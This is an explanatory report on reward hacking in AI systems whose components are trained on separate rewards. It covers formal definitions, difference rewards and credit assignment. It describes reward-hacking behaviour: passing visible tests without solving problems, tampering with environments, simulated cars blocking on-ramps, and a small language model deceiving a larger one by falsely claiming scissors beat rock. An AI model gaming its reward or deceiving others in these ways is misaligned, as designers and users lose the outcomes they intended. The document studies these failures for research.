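# Reward hacking when the parts of an AI system are trained on separate rewards

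## Components, their rewards and the designers' goal

Many AI systems consist of several parts, and developers often train each part on its own score. One language model may draft a plan, another carry it out and another grade the result, or several models may answer the same question while a router picks which answer reaches the user. The developers care about the output of the whole system, but training changes each part according to its own score, and some ways of raising that score leave the system's output no better or make it worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward gaming. In a system with many parts, it can come from two errors. A part's score may fit the whole system's score badly, or the whole system's score may be a bad measure of what the developers want. The main reason to distinguish these errors is that fixing one doesn't fix the other.

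### Training on reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action it could take in each situation. For a language model, an action is a piece of text.

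A large family of training methods, policy gradients, adjusts the policy by making each action likelier in proportion to the reward that followed it. Suppose that agent i has parameters θ_i, that it has seen a history h, and that it takes action a_i with probability π_i(a_i | h). If the number g_i comes back as its reward, the update is

θ_i ← θ_i + α · g_i · ∇ log π_i(a_i | h)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes a_i more probable, and α is a small step size. Developers usually subtract a typical reward from g_i first, so that actions with worse results than usual become less probable. The update depends on the outcome only through this one number, which contains no information about why the outcome occurred.

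In this report, a component is any part of an AI system that training updates on its own signal. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, give a general description of such systems. Agents act in layers, and each agent receives the prompt and the outputs of earlier layers. A mechanism turns the agents' outputs into one final answer, and only that answer receives a reward. For example, a planner, a solver and a critic acting in turn form three one-agent layers, while a pool of competing agents under a router forms a single layer. A training rule then converts the one reward into a signal for each agent. Components can also share a model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a planner and an executor that share the weights of one language model. Each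 attempt produces an update for each role, with its own adjustments to the reward.

Credit assignment is the problem of turning one result into a signal for each component. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) illustrates it with warehouse robots assembling furniture, where someone has to decide how much reward a robot should get for picking up a screw and how two robots should split the credit for a tabletop they lifted together. Giving every component the final score provides little guidance, because a long piece of joint work produces only one such number. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that this number reveals little about which step or agent caused the result. Designers therefore write extra criteria for individual components. According to *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026),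 rewards from the end task fit the objective but are ambiguous for each agent, while handcrafted criteria may introduce reward hacking.

### Goal, score and signal

The designers' goal, U, is what the designers want from the whole system, whether or not anyone measures it. The aggregate reward, G, is the measured score of the whole system's result, used as a stand-in for U. The local signal, g_i, is the number that training uses to update component i. The local gap is the disagreement between g_i and G, and the specification gap is the disagreement between G and U.

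Suppose a magazine owner wants readers to come away well informed (U) but has no practical way to check that, so the owner tracks the number of copies sold (G). The writer earns a fee for each article the editor accepts, and the editor earns a fee for each article checked. If the writer replaces four well-researched articles a month with ten thin ones, and the editor, who loses money by reading slowly, accepts them all, both incomes rise by a factor of two and a half. Readers notice, and sales fall. This is a local gap, and it is awkward because the writer's fee depends on the editor's decisions, so a badly chosen fee for the editor also makes the writer's fee a worse incentive.

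If the owner instead pays the writer and the editor a share of sales, the local gap closes. But if alarming half-truths sell better than sober reporting, the writer has a reason to supply them and the editor has no reason to object. Readers end up worse informed even though every business figure improves. Further changes to the fees won't help, because the problem is that success is measured by copies sold.

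The two gaps do not simply add together. An editor who gets a bonus for every factual error caught might cut half-truths and reduce the magazine's sales as a result. The local gap is then open, but the cuts further the owner's real aim.

Ben-Gal and Tong define precisely what it means for g_i to agree with G in policy-gradient training. They call an agent's signal gradient-correct if the update it produces equals, on average, the gradient of the system's expected reward with respect to that agent's parameters. Rewarding every agent with G itself meets this condition. A related condition applies to single actions. An agent's local signal is factored if, whenever that agent alone changes its action, the signal rises exactly when G rises.

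*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) traces many cases where designers choose a bad G to two mistakes. One is misjudging how small rewards add up, as with a racing agent that loops through checkpoints for points and never finishes the race. The other is failing to foresee which actions will earn the most reward, as when an agent exploits a bug in its environment.

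### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training reward in a way that fails to serve, or harms, the goal the reward stands for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it similarly and counts several mechanisms as reward hacking, including passing the visible tests without solving the problem, tampering with the environment that runs the code, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Both definitions are vague about how much harm counts and what it should be compared with. Two formal definitions try to settle this in different ways.

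Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions over a set of policies. Write J_1(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under the first function and J_2(π) for its total under the second. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

Here the first function is the proxy and the second is the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable, and improving it never lowers the true reward.

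Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the householder. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy but is worth less to the householder. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but is worth 1 to the householder instead of 2.

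The proxy is no longer harmless if the robot can act at random. A policy of always cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and has a true value of 1. A policy of cleaning the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time earns 0.9 and has a true value of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but loses almost half the true value. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, a region in which every action probability can shift a little), two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. Other unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs an extra condition to rule out a degenerate case.

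Neural networks have action probabilities that shift by small amounts, so the discouraging result is the relevant one for them. Hold all other components fixed, and take g_i as the proxy and G as the true reward. Provided that the component can affect both, g_i must either rank its policies exactly as G does or be hackable. (The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current ones, so for a real system this is an idealisation.)

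Unhackability is also not transitive. On a limited set of policies, g_i can be unhackable against G, and G against U, while g_i is hackable against U. This happens if G gives equal scores to two policies that g_i and U rank in opposite orders.

The paper that introduced this definition calls it "arguably too strict". The definition is symmetric, so a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward counts against the proxy just as the reverse would, even if training would almost never find that policy. The paper gives the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. A hackable pair also shows only that a harmful step exists, not that training will take it.

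Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from how designers pick proxies: they picture ordinary behaviour and choose a number that goes along with success there. Their definition therefore needs a reference policy, typically the model's behaviour before the training in question. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. (The same definition yields a method of prevention, a penalty for straying from the reference policy.)

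One case on which the definitions disagree is an absurd proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, this proxy is about as hackable relative to the true reward as a proxy can be. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not count optimising it as reward hacking, however disastrous the result, because it was never a plausible proxy.

The two definitions also disagree about proxies that rank some policies wrongly but still lead to improvement, and this disagreement matters more in practice. The earlier robot's proxy, which rewards only cleaning the attic, is hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues. If the reference policy cleans each room with probability 0.5, its work is worth 1.5 on average. The proxy correlates with the true value (the coefficient is about 0.58), and a robot that learns from it to clean only the attic does work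 worth 1. Because that is less than 1.5, Laidlaw and colleagues would call it hacking. If the reference policy instead cleans each room with probability 0.25, its work is worth 0.75 on average. The proxy, the correlation and the trained robot are unchanged, but the robot now does better than the reference policy, so its behavior no longer counts as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

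Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to leaving the reference policy a free choice, because it may itself be rather good, and doing worse than it need not mean doing harm. With a single point of comparison, a policy that falls just short of the reference also receives the same verdict as one that falls disastrously short. They propose comparing the outcome with what would have happened had nobody deployed the agent, and measuring the size of a loss against a second point, the much lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

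Conversely, leaving ties aside, anything Laidlaw and colleagues count as hacking also makes the pair of proxy and true rewards hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because moving from the reference policy to the optimised one raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues' definition is therefore better for warning designers about a signal they have not yet used. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition suits a system that already exists, as long as whoever applies it states the reference policy.

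Neither definition mentions a motive. Saying that a component pursues its reward means only that training makes actions followed by a high g_i more likely. It doesn't imply that the model wants reward, or wants anything. Whether trained agents come to seek reward for its own sake is a separate, empirical question. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the divergence between proxy and true quality as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser's intent. Similarly, if a magazine gives more work to writers who produce short articles, its pages fill with thin pieces whether those writers sincerely prefer short articles or write them only to get more work.

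### Sorting the cases

When a system of several components does badly, the definitions help to tell apart four situations that can look alike from outside.

A component's reward g_i may rise while the designers' goal G falls. One example is the writer producing ten thin articles. Another is an answering model that earns reward whenever the router selects it and learns to sound more convincing than a rival that is more often right. This is reward hacking with g_i as the proxy and G as the true reward, and the fix is to change g_i.

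G may rise while U falls. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a traffic simulator, where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. When trained on average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under a reference policy modelled on human driving to −57,380, the median of five runs; training on commute time directly reached −930. In a simulator of diabetes care, with a proxy that prioritised the cost of insulin over the patient's health, the true reward fell from −72,600 to −599,000. Better credit assignment would not fix this, because telling each car exactly how much it contributed to average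 speed would only have helped the cars coordinate the blockade.

Such experiments cannot measure U itself, so they have to use a second reward function in its place. In their language model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model for this and found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation.

G may also fall, or stop improving, without any component gaining. This is a learning failure, and mistaking it for gaming leads designers to fix the wrong thing. Zhang describes one such case, which a method called Dr. MAS addresses. GRPO, a common training procedure, scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts. When it is applied unchanged to several agents with very different rewards, it uses one average for all of them, and the updates become unstable. The rewards were not at fault. Dr. MAS uses each agent's own statistics instead, and its developers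 report stable training where the standard version diverged, along with a gain of 5.6% on mathematics tasks. Designers can usually recognise a learning failure from the local signals, which stagnate or fall along with G.

Lastly, a component may receive reward for work that others did. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that when every agent gets the final score, two agents receive the same learning signal even if one of them contributes little or harms the result. This isn't reward hacking against G under either definition, because the local signal is G itself, so an agent can't raise one while lowering the other. The problem is credit assignment, because training reinforces whatever the idle agent happened to be doing.

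The same can happen when only the selected agent gets the reward. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, a router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's otherwise, and both answers are correct. The system would still score 1 without agent 1, so agent 1 adds nothing, yet it earns 0.8 on average. Nobody is worse off on that question, but agent 1's reward now differs from G, and it can gain by taking selections away from a rival with a better answer. The final scores alone would not reveal that an agent adds nothing. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that two systems can have identical agents and identical distributions of G even though one agent's action affects the expected reward in the first system and never in the second. Telling the systems apart requires records that pair each reward with what each agent did.

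## When a component's reward agrees with the system's reward

A single component has difficulty learning from the final score, but rewarding it for its own part can make the whole system perform worse. In the late 1990s David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how far one reward signal can avoid both problems. They were interested in satellites, network routers and other machines too numerous to control from one place, each running its own learning algorithm. Their main proposal was to reward each machine for the difference it makes to the system's reward, G.

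### Four drivers and two roads

Four drivers travel to the same town every morning. Road A takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it, and road B always takes 4 minutes. The designers set the system's reward, G, to minus the total driving time, which is n² + 4(4 − n) minutes when n drivers take road A.

| Drivers on A (n) | Total minutes (−G) | Reward on A for own time | Difference reward on A |
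|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | – | – |
| 1 | 13 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 12 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 13 | −3 | −5 |
| 4 | 16 | −4 | −7 |

On road B both kinds of reward are −4, whatever n is.

The best split is two and two. But suppose each driver's reward is minus that driver's own travel time. With two drivers on A, a driver on B takes 4 minutes and could take 3 by switching, so one switches. Three drivers are now on A, and the total travel time is 13 minutes. The last driver on B would take 4 minutes on either road, so they may stay or switch. If they switch, the total is 16 minutes, the same as if road A didn't exist. No driver on A can gain by going back, so the drivers settle at n = 3 or n = 4.

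Now let each driver's reward be G minus what G would have been without that driver. A driver on A adds n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1 minutes to the total, which is the driver's own n minutes plus one minute of delay for each of the other n − 1 drivers on A. A driver on B adds 4 minutes. When two drivers are on A, each of them gets −3 and would get −4 on B, while each driver on B gets −4 and would get −5 as the third driver on A. No driver gains by switching routes. At any other split, some driver gains by switching, and the switch brings n closer to 2.

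### Factored signals

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a whole system factored when every agent's signal is. With a_i for what agent i does and a_−i for what everyone else does, the condition for every pair of alternatives a_i and a_i′ is

g_i(a_i, a_−i) ≥ g_i(a_i′, a_−i) exactly when G(a_i, a_−i) ≥ G(a_i′, a_−i)

A reward based on a driver's own travel time fails this test. When the third driver moves to A, that driver's reward rises by one and G falls by one.

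The condition does not limit how the other agents' rewards change. When a second driver joins A under difference rewards, the total falls from 13 to 12, but the reward of the driver already there drops from −1 to −3.

A weaker condition is that any change which raises every agent's reward also raises G. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) explains why this offers little protection, using the example of a rush-hour freeway with no metering lights. Drivers' travel times satisfy the condition because they add up to the total. But each driver's learning algorithm changes only that driver's behaviour, and only when that driver gains. Nothing steers the system towards changes that benefit every driver, which are the only changes the condition covers. Local rewards that sum exactly to G can therefore still produce a very bad G.

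Difference rewards always pass the stricter test. Let g_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − D_i(a_−i), where D_i can be any quantity that doesn't depend on what agent i does. If agent i alone changes its action, D_i is the same before and after, so

g_i(a_i′, a_−i) − g_i(a_i, a_−i) = G(a_i′, a_−i) − G(a_i, a_−i)

The two sides always have the same sign, so the signal is factored.

Wolpert and Tumer prove that a signal is factored if and only if it is an increasing function of G, where the function may differ for each combination of the other agents' actions. A factored signal can still favour the wrong action, because training responds to average rewards and an increasing function can change which action has the higher average. Say an agent has a safe action that always gives G = 2 and a risky one that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, depending on what the others do. The safe action has the higher average,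 2 compared with 1.5. If the local signal is G³, the averages are 8 and 13.5, so training favours the risky action. G³ is therefore hackable with respect to G in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, even though it is factored. A difference reward doesn't have this problem, because it changes by exactly as much as G does when the agent changes its action.

### How much of the signal is the agent's own doing

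Rewarding everyone with G is the simplest factored scheme (D_i is zero). Wolpert and Tumer's objection to it is that an agent in a large system can hardly detect its own influence on the result. They measure this with a ratio they call learnability. The numerator is how much g_i changes, on average, if agent i's action is different and the others' actions stay as they were. The denominator is how much g_i changes if agent i's action stays the same and the others' actions are different:

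learnability = average |g_i(a_i′, a_−i) − g_i(a_i, a_−i)| ÷ average |g_i(a_i, a_−i′) − g_i(a_i, a_−i)|

Comparing this value for two candidate signals shows which one the same agent will probably learn from more easily, but a single value has no meaning alone.

Learnability is infinite when the signal depends only on the agent's own action. In general, such a signal can't also be factored. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, one agent picks a number x, the other picks a number y, and G = x · y. Raising x raises G if y is positive and lowers it if y is negative. A signal that depends only on x ranks x = 1 and x = −1 in the same order whatever y is, so it must be wrong for one sign of y. The same is true of any system in which an agent's best action depends on what the others are doing. This includes the drivers, since road A is the right choice for a driver only when at most one other car is on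 it.

Designers can still insist on a factored signal and then look for the D_i that leaves the least noise. The Wonderful Life utility compares the actual result with the result when agent i's action is replaced by some fixed action c_i:

g_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i)

The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which the hero sees his town as it would have been without him. In the drivers' difference reward, c_i is staying at home. Any fixed c_i makes the signal factored, but some choices remove more noise than others.

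Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, also describe the Aristocrat utility, which subtracts an average over everything agent i might have done:

g_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − Σ f(a) · G(a, a_−i)

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a, and f gives each one a weight. Under some approximations, this reward has the highest learnability of any difference reward. However, computing it requires evaluating G for every alternative action. That is easy for a driver choosing between two roads, but a model whose action is a page of text has too many alternatives, so designers would have to average over a sample.

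Subtracting a term from G doesn't automatically reduce noise. Suppose each of the four drivers picks a road by tossing a coin. For a driver who has already chosen, the other three coin tosses give G a variance of 1.5. They give the Wonderful Life reward a variance of 3 on road A and 0 on road B, so its average variance is the same as G's. The Aristocrat reward, with equal weight on the two roads, has a variance of 0.75 on both. The Wonderful Life reward is less noisy than G in large systems, where most of the other agents barely interact with agent i and their contributions cancel in the subtraction.

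Actions with later consequences need more care, because D_i must not depend on agent i's action even indirectly. Take a planner that writes a plan and a solver that reads it and produces the answer. A designer might compute the planner's difference reward by deleting the plan from the record, keeping the solver's answer and scoring it again. The score stays the same because the answer does, so the planner's reward is zero whether the plan is good or bad. The subtracted term did depend on the plan, through the answer. Wolpert and Tumer solve this by replacing everything the agent's action influences, which they call its effect set. Here that means blanking out the answer as well. The planner's reward is then G minus a constant for the task. This reward is factored, but the solver's mistakes affect it as much as they affect G. In general, the method removes less noise when a component influences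 more of the system.

The Wonderful Life reward has the practical advantage that designers don't need to work out what would have happened without the agent, since the altered record doesn't have to be a possible history of the system. They do need to know the effect set, but usually they can only guess it. In a simulation of packet routing, Wolpert and Tumer gave routers Wonderful Life rewards based on guessed effect sets. These routers achieved better total throughput than a conventional system in which each router always knew the exact shortest paths and used them without regard to the congestion it caused.

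### The bar problem

The best-known test of these ideas is a version of a puzzle by the economist W. Brian Arthur. People decide each week whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. If they all predict a quiet night, they all go, and the prediction is wrong.

In the version by Wolpert and colleagues, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with y visitors adds y · exp(−y/6) to the world reward, which is G here. This amount is greatest, at about 2.2, when there are six visitors. Six visitors on every night would take only 42 agents, a quarter of the total. The best arrangement therefore puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, which then adds almost nothing to G.

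Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each of the seven nights. After a visit, it moved that night's estimate towards the reward it had just received. It chose nights at random, favouring those with high estimates, and its choices became less random over time. The experimenters compared three rewards, using the same learning settings for each. Under uniform division, the visitors on a night split that night's reward equally. Under the shared reward, every agent received the whole week's world reward. Under the Wonderful Life reward, each agent received the world reward minus what the world reward would have been if that agent had stayed at home.

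In a typical run, the world reward at week 2,000 was 13.05 with Wonderful Life rewards, 6.01 with the shared reward and 3.25 with uniform division. The Wonderful Life agents had found the best arrangement. Agents with the shared reward found it too, but they took an average of 6,500 weeks over 50 runs, more than thirty times as long as the Wonderful Life agents. In an easier variant where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the Wonderful Life agents. Uniform division gave poor results that worsened as the agents learned.

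Under uniform division, an agent's share of a night with y visitors is exp(−y/6), which always falls as the crowd grows. An agent among the 132 gets practically nothing and would get 0.31 by joining one of the nights with six visitors. All 132 have this incentive, so they spread out until there are 24 agents on every night and every night is too crowded. Under the Wonderful Life reward, a seventh visitor reduces the night's value from 2.21 to 2.18 and so gets about −0.03. One more agent in a crowd of 132 does no measurable harm and gets roughly zero, so the agents in the crowd have no reason to leave.

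An agent can also calculate its Wonderful Life reward from the attendance on its own night, while for the shared reward someone has to collect figures for all seven nights and announce the result. Wolpert and Tumer estimate that the Wonderful Life reward is about 11 times as learnable as the shared reward, although their formula gives about 23 times for 168 agents spread evenly over the week. Either number is consistent with agents learning much faster from the Wonderful Life reward.

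These are old experiments with very simple agents, each choosing one of seven options a week. They were also not perfectly factored, because one agent's choice affects what other agents learn and therefore where they go in later weeks, but the approximation was evidently close enough here.

Later experiments suggest that the choice of D_i can matter a lot. Tumer and Wolpert simulated 100 faulty measuring devices, each with an agent that decided whether to include it in a group whose errors should average out to nearly zero. They tried the shared reward, the Wonderful Life utility and the Aristocrat utility, all of which are factored, on 20 sets of devices with 50 runs each. Agents with the shared reward struggled to learn, and those with the Aristocrat utility did best. As the number of devices grew, only the Aristocrat agents improved faster than a method that picked devices at random. With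 1,000 devices, the Aristocrat agents did up to twenty times better than a simple search for improvements.

### What a factored signal leaves open

A factored signal rewards a component for a change only if that change would raise G while the other components stay as they are. The components can therefore get stuck in a combination of choices that is not the best one. Suppose that two components exchange files and each must choose format X or format Y. G is 10 if both use Y, 6 if both use X, and 0 if they differ. Once both use X, switching alone lowers G from 6 to 0, so every factored signal penalises the switch. Wolpert and Tumer prove only that the stable points of a factored system are local maxima of G.

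The guarantee also applies only when one component changes and the rest stay fixed. When a planner and an executor share the weights of one language model, an update to the planner changes the executor too. Even if each role's signal is factored, the combined change may not improve the system's reward.

The most serious limitation has to do with G itself. Suppose that each car on road B does harm, perhaps through noise outside a hospital, that the designers consider as bad as 3 minutes of driving. They care about this but have left it out of the score. The true cost is then the total driving time plus 3 minutes for each car on B:

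| Drivers on A (n) | Total minutes (−G) | Harm on B | True cost (−U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The drivers rewarded for their own time settled at n = 3 or 4, with a true cost of 16. Those on difference rewards settled at n = 2, with a true cost of 18. Aligning the drivers with G improved the measured result but raised the true cost. Rewarding drivers for their own time had kept cars off road B, so the local gap had been hiding the effect of the specification gap.

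The remedy is to correct G, as with the magazine judged by copies sold. If the score includes the 3 minutes, the difference reward on B becomes −7, the drivers settle at n = 3 or 4 again, and the true cost is 16, the lowest possible. Before improving credit assignment, designers should check what happens to U when G rises, because a system may do more damage as it becomes more efficient at pursuing a bad score.

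### Team incentives and the price of anarchy

Economists reached a very similar construction. Theodore Groves studied how an organisation can pay its members so that they truthfully report what the centre needs to know. In a Groves mechanism, each member gains or loses exactly as much as the whole team does, apart from a payment that doesn't depend on that member's own report, so nobody benefits by misreporting. The algebra is the same as for the difference reward, but Groves had to deal with people who already have preferences. Wolpert and Tumer argue that designers of artificial agents can choose the whole reward, so they need to worry about whether the agent can learn from it rather than about getting honest reports. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari tested this in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, with 100 simulated consumers who each picked three of four music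 formats. One reward compared the result with the consumer choosing no format at all, which they describe as essentially the Groves mechanism. Another compared it with the consumer choosing all four, and did better by over two orders of magnitude, according to their summary. Both rewards are factored, so the difference presumably came from learnability.

The price of anarchy measures how much a system loses when its members each follow their own interests. It is the total cost at the worst stable outcome divided by the lowest possible total cost. For the four drivers rewarded for their own time, it is 16/12, or about 1.33, and difference rewards reduce it to 1. Factored signals don't always reduce it that far. The two components stuck on format X, for example, score 6 when they could score 10. The ratio also depends on which costs it includes. If the harm on road B is counted, the price of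 anarchy is 18/16, or about 1.13, for the drivers on difference rewards and 1 for the drivers rewarded for their own time.

### Language models rewarded for their own payoff

Wolpert and Tumer's agents started with no learned behavior. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of human text, and has usually had some training to be cooperative, so it might resist learning to act selfishly even when that is rewarded. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this on three two-player games in which each player can gain at the other's expense but both do badly if both try.

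One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers removed the game's name from the instructions and called the moves A and B, so that the models couldn't simply recall the right strategy. In another game, the players divided hats, books and balls, and both could see the items' values.

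The third, Trust-and-Split, required conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. The best joint policy is to be honest about the hands and let the winner take every coin, which earns 100 points per round, or 50 per player on average. But if the player with the losing hand also asks for all ten coins, each player gets five, so that player gains 5 points and the other loses 50.

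The researchers trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each player with its own payoff. All of them ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started out cooperative enough to score better than greedy play would, but lost that advantage as training went on. In Trust-and-Split, the players told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins. They averaged 27.5 points per round, exactly what two players who always demand everything would get.

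As in the drivers' situation, the individual payoffs add up to the joint payoff, yet each player can raise its own payoff in ways that lower the total. This counts as a local gap if one designer runs the system and wants the pair to do well together. If the players bargain for different owners, there is no common G to diverge from, though both owners still end up with less than they could have had.

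When Piche and colleagues instead gave both players the sum of the payoffs, which is factored with respect to the joint payoff, the average in Trust-and-Split rose to 49.9. These cooperators did badly when paired with the greedy players, getting 17.5 points per round while their opponents got 50.6. Their training had given them no reason to guard against a partner with a different reward.

A small Qwen model trained on its own payoff also learned to exploit a much larger model, a fixed copy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. The small model's earnings rose while its opponent's fell. Sometimes the small model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this.

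The researchers' own remedy, adapted from an earlier method called Advantage Alignment, doesn't use a factored signal. Let A_t be how much better than usual the agent did from turn t onwards, and B_t the same quantity for the other player. The training signal for turn t is

A_t + β γ · B_t · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_k

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ makes recent turns count for more. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive and training reinforces moves that help the other player. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces moves that hurt the other player. Such a signal will sometimes reward an agent for lowering the joint payoff, which a factored signal never does. In exchange, the agent learns to retaliate and becomes harder to exploit.

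In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other, compared with 49.9 for pure cooperators. Against greedy players they scored 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, a far smaller loss than the cooperators had. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a selfish newcomer against it, the newcomer learned to cooperate because cooperating now earned the most reward. The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, and with Olmo, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output.

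## Giving every component the team's reward

The simplest way to close the local gap is to reward every component with G. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend this for teams of language models, because individual rewards take careful design and can give the agents conflicting incentives. Yet teams with a shared reward often learn slowly, and some end up with one member doing nearly all the work. Much of this is due to noise in each component's reward, because G also depends on what every other component did. The local gap can't be the cause, since g_i and G are the same number.

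### Why the average update is correct

In the 1980s, before deep learning, Andrew Barto studied networks of simple units that each learned by trial and error from a single reward broadcast to all of them. He called the units self-interested because each one adjusted only to raise its own reward, but they cooperated because they all received the same reward. From 2011 onwards, Philip Thomas's work on "coagent networks" described this cooperation in terms of policy gradients. If each unit treats the rest of the network as part of its environment and follows its own policy gradient on the shared reward, the units together follow the gradient of the whole network's performance.

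The reason is short. Agent i's parameters θ_i affect the expected reward, E[G], only by changing the probabilities of agent i's own actions. The gradient of E[G] with respect to θ_i is therefore

E[G · ∇ log π_i(a_i | h)]

which is exactly the average update that shared reward produces.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove a lemma about what designers may subtract from G without spoiling this. Let B be any quantity whose average, given the history h, doesn't depend on agent i's action. Its average effect on the update is

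E[B | h] · Σ_a π_i(a | h) ∇ log π_i(a | h) = E[B | h] · ∇ Σ_a π_i(a | h) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A quantity like B is called a baseline. Subtracting the average score, a teammate's score or a difference reward's D_i leaves the average update where it was. The only reason to prefer one of them is that it makes individual updates less noisy.

The lemma also bears on the complaint that sharing the team's reward rewards idle agents. If an agent's output has no effect on G, then G is itself a baseline for that agent, and its average update is zero. The updates from the team's successes and failures cancel out over many attempts, so they don't train the agent to start working, but its behaviour drifts in the meantime.

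### Other agents' luck

Suppose n agents each write one section of a document, and G is the number of good sections. Each agent has one parameter, θ, which sets its probability of writing a good section, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If p = 0.5 for every agent, the factor ∇ log π is ½ after a good section and −½ after a bad one. Training subtracts the average score, n/2, from G before each update.

The average update is then ¼ for any n, which is in the right direction. Its standard deviation is √(n − 1)/4, which equals the average with two agents, is three times the average with ten, and is ten times the average with 101. With ten agents, about a quarter of the updates go the wrong way. For example, if an agent writes a good section but most of the other agents write bad ones, training can make that agent less likely to write good sections. Another quarter of the updates are zero. Suppose each agent's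 reward is instead G minus the number of good sections the others wrote. If the average of this reward, ½, is subtracted from it, every update is exactly ¼.

Ben-Gal and Tong split this noise into three parts. They consider agents that act at the same time, without seeing one another's outputs. Let ω be the squared length of ∇ log π_i, let β be the baseline that a training signal subtracts, and let ζ be whatever randomness remains in the signal once all the agents' outputs are fixed. The variance of agent i's update is

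floor + E[ω · (β − B\*)²] + E[ω · ζ²]

B\* is the best possible baseline, a prediction of G from the other agents' outputs that gives more weight to cases with a large ω. The floor is the noise that would remain with that baseline and no other randomness. The middle term grows as the baseline gets further from B\*. The last term covers other randomness, such as a router's random choice or errors in estimating a contribution.

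In the document example, B\* is ½ plus the number of good sections the other agents wrote. The floor and the last term are both zero, so all the noise comes from using n/2 as the baseline, which doesn't depend on how well the others did.

Noise matters because it limits how far training can safely move at each step. For plain gradient updates, Ben-Gal and Tong note that a step of size α improves the expected reward, on average, whenever

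α < 2 · ‖∇J‖² / (L · E‖u‖²)

Here J is the expected reward, u is the noisy update, and L bounds how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Halving the mean square of u doubles the largest step that this formula guarantees is safe.

### Three agents and nine agents

Ben-Gal and Tong tested these predictions on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each agent was a small Llama model with its own trainable adapter and its own instructions. All the agents answered each problem, a router picked one answer, and only that answer received a grade during training.

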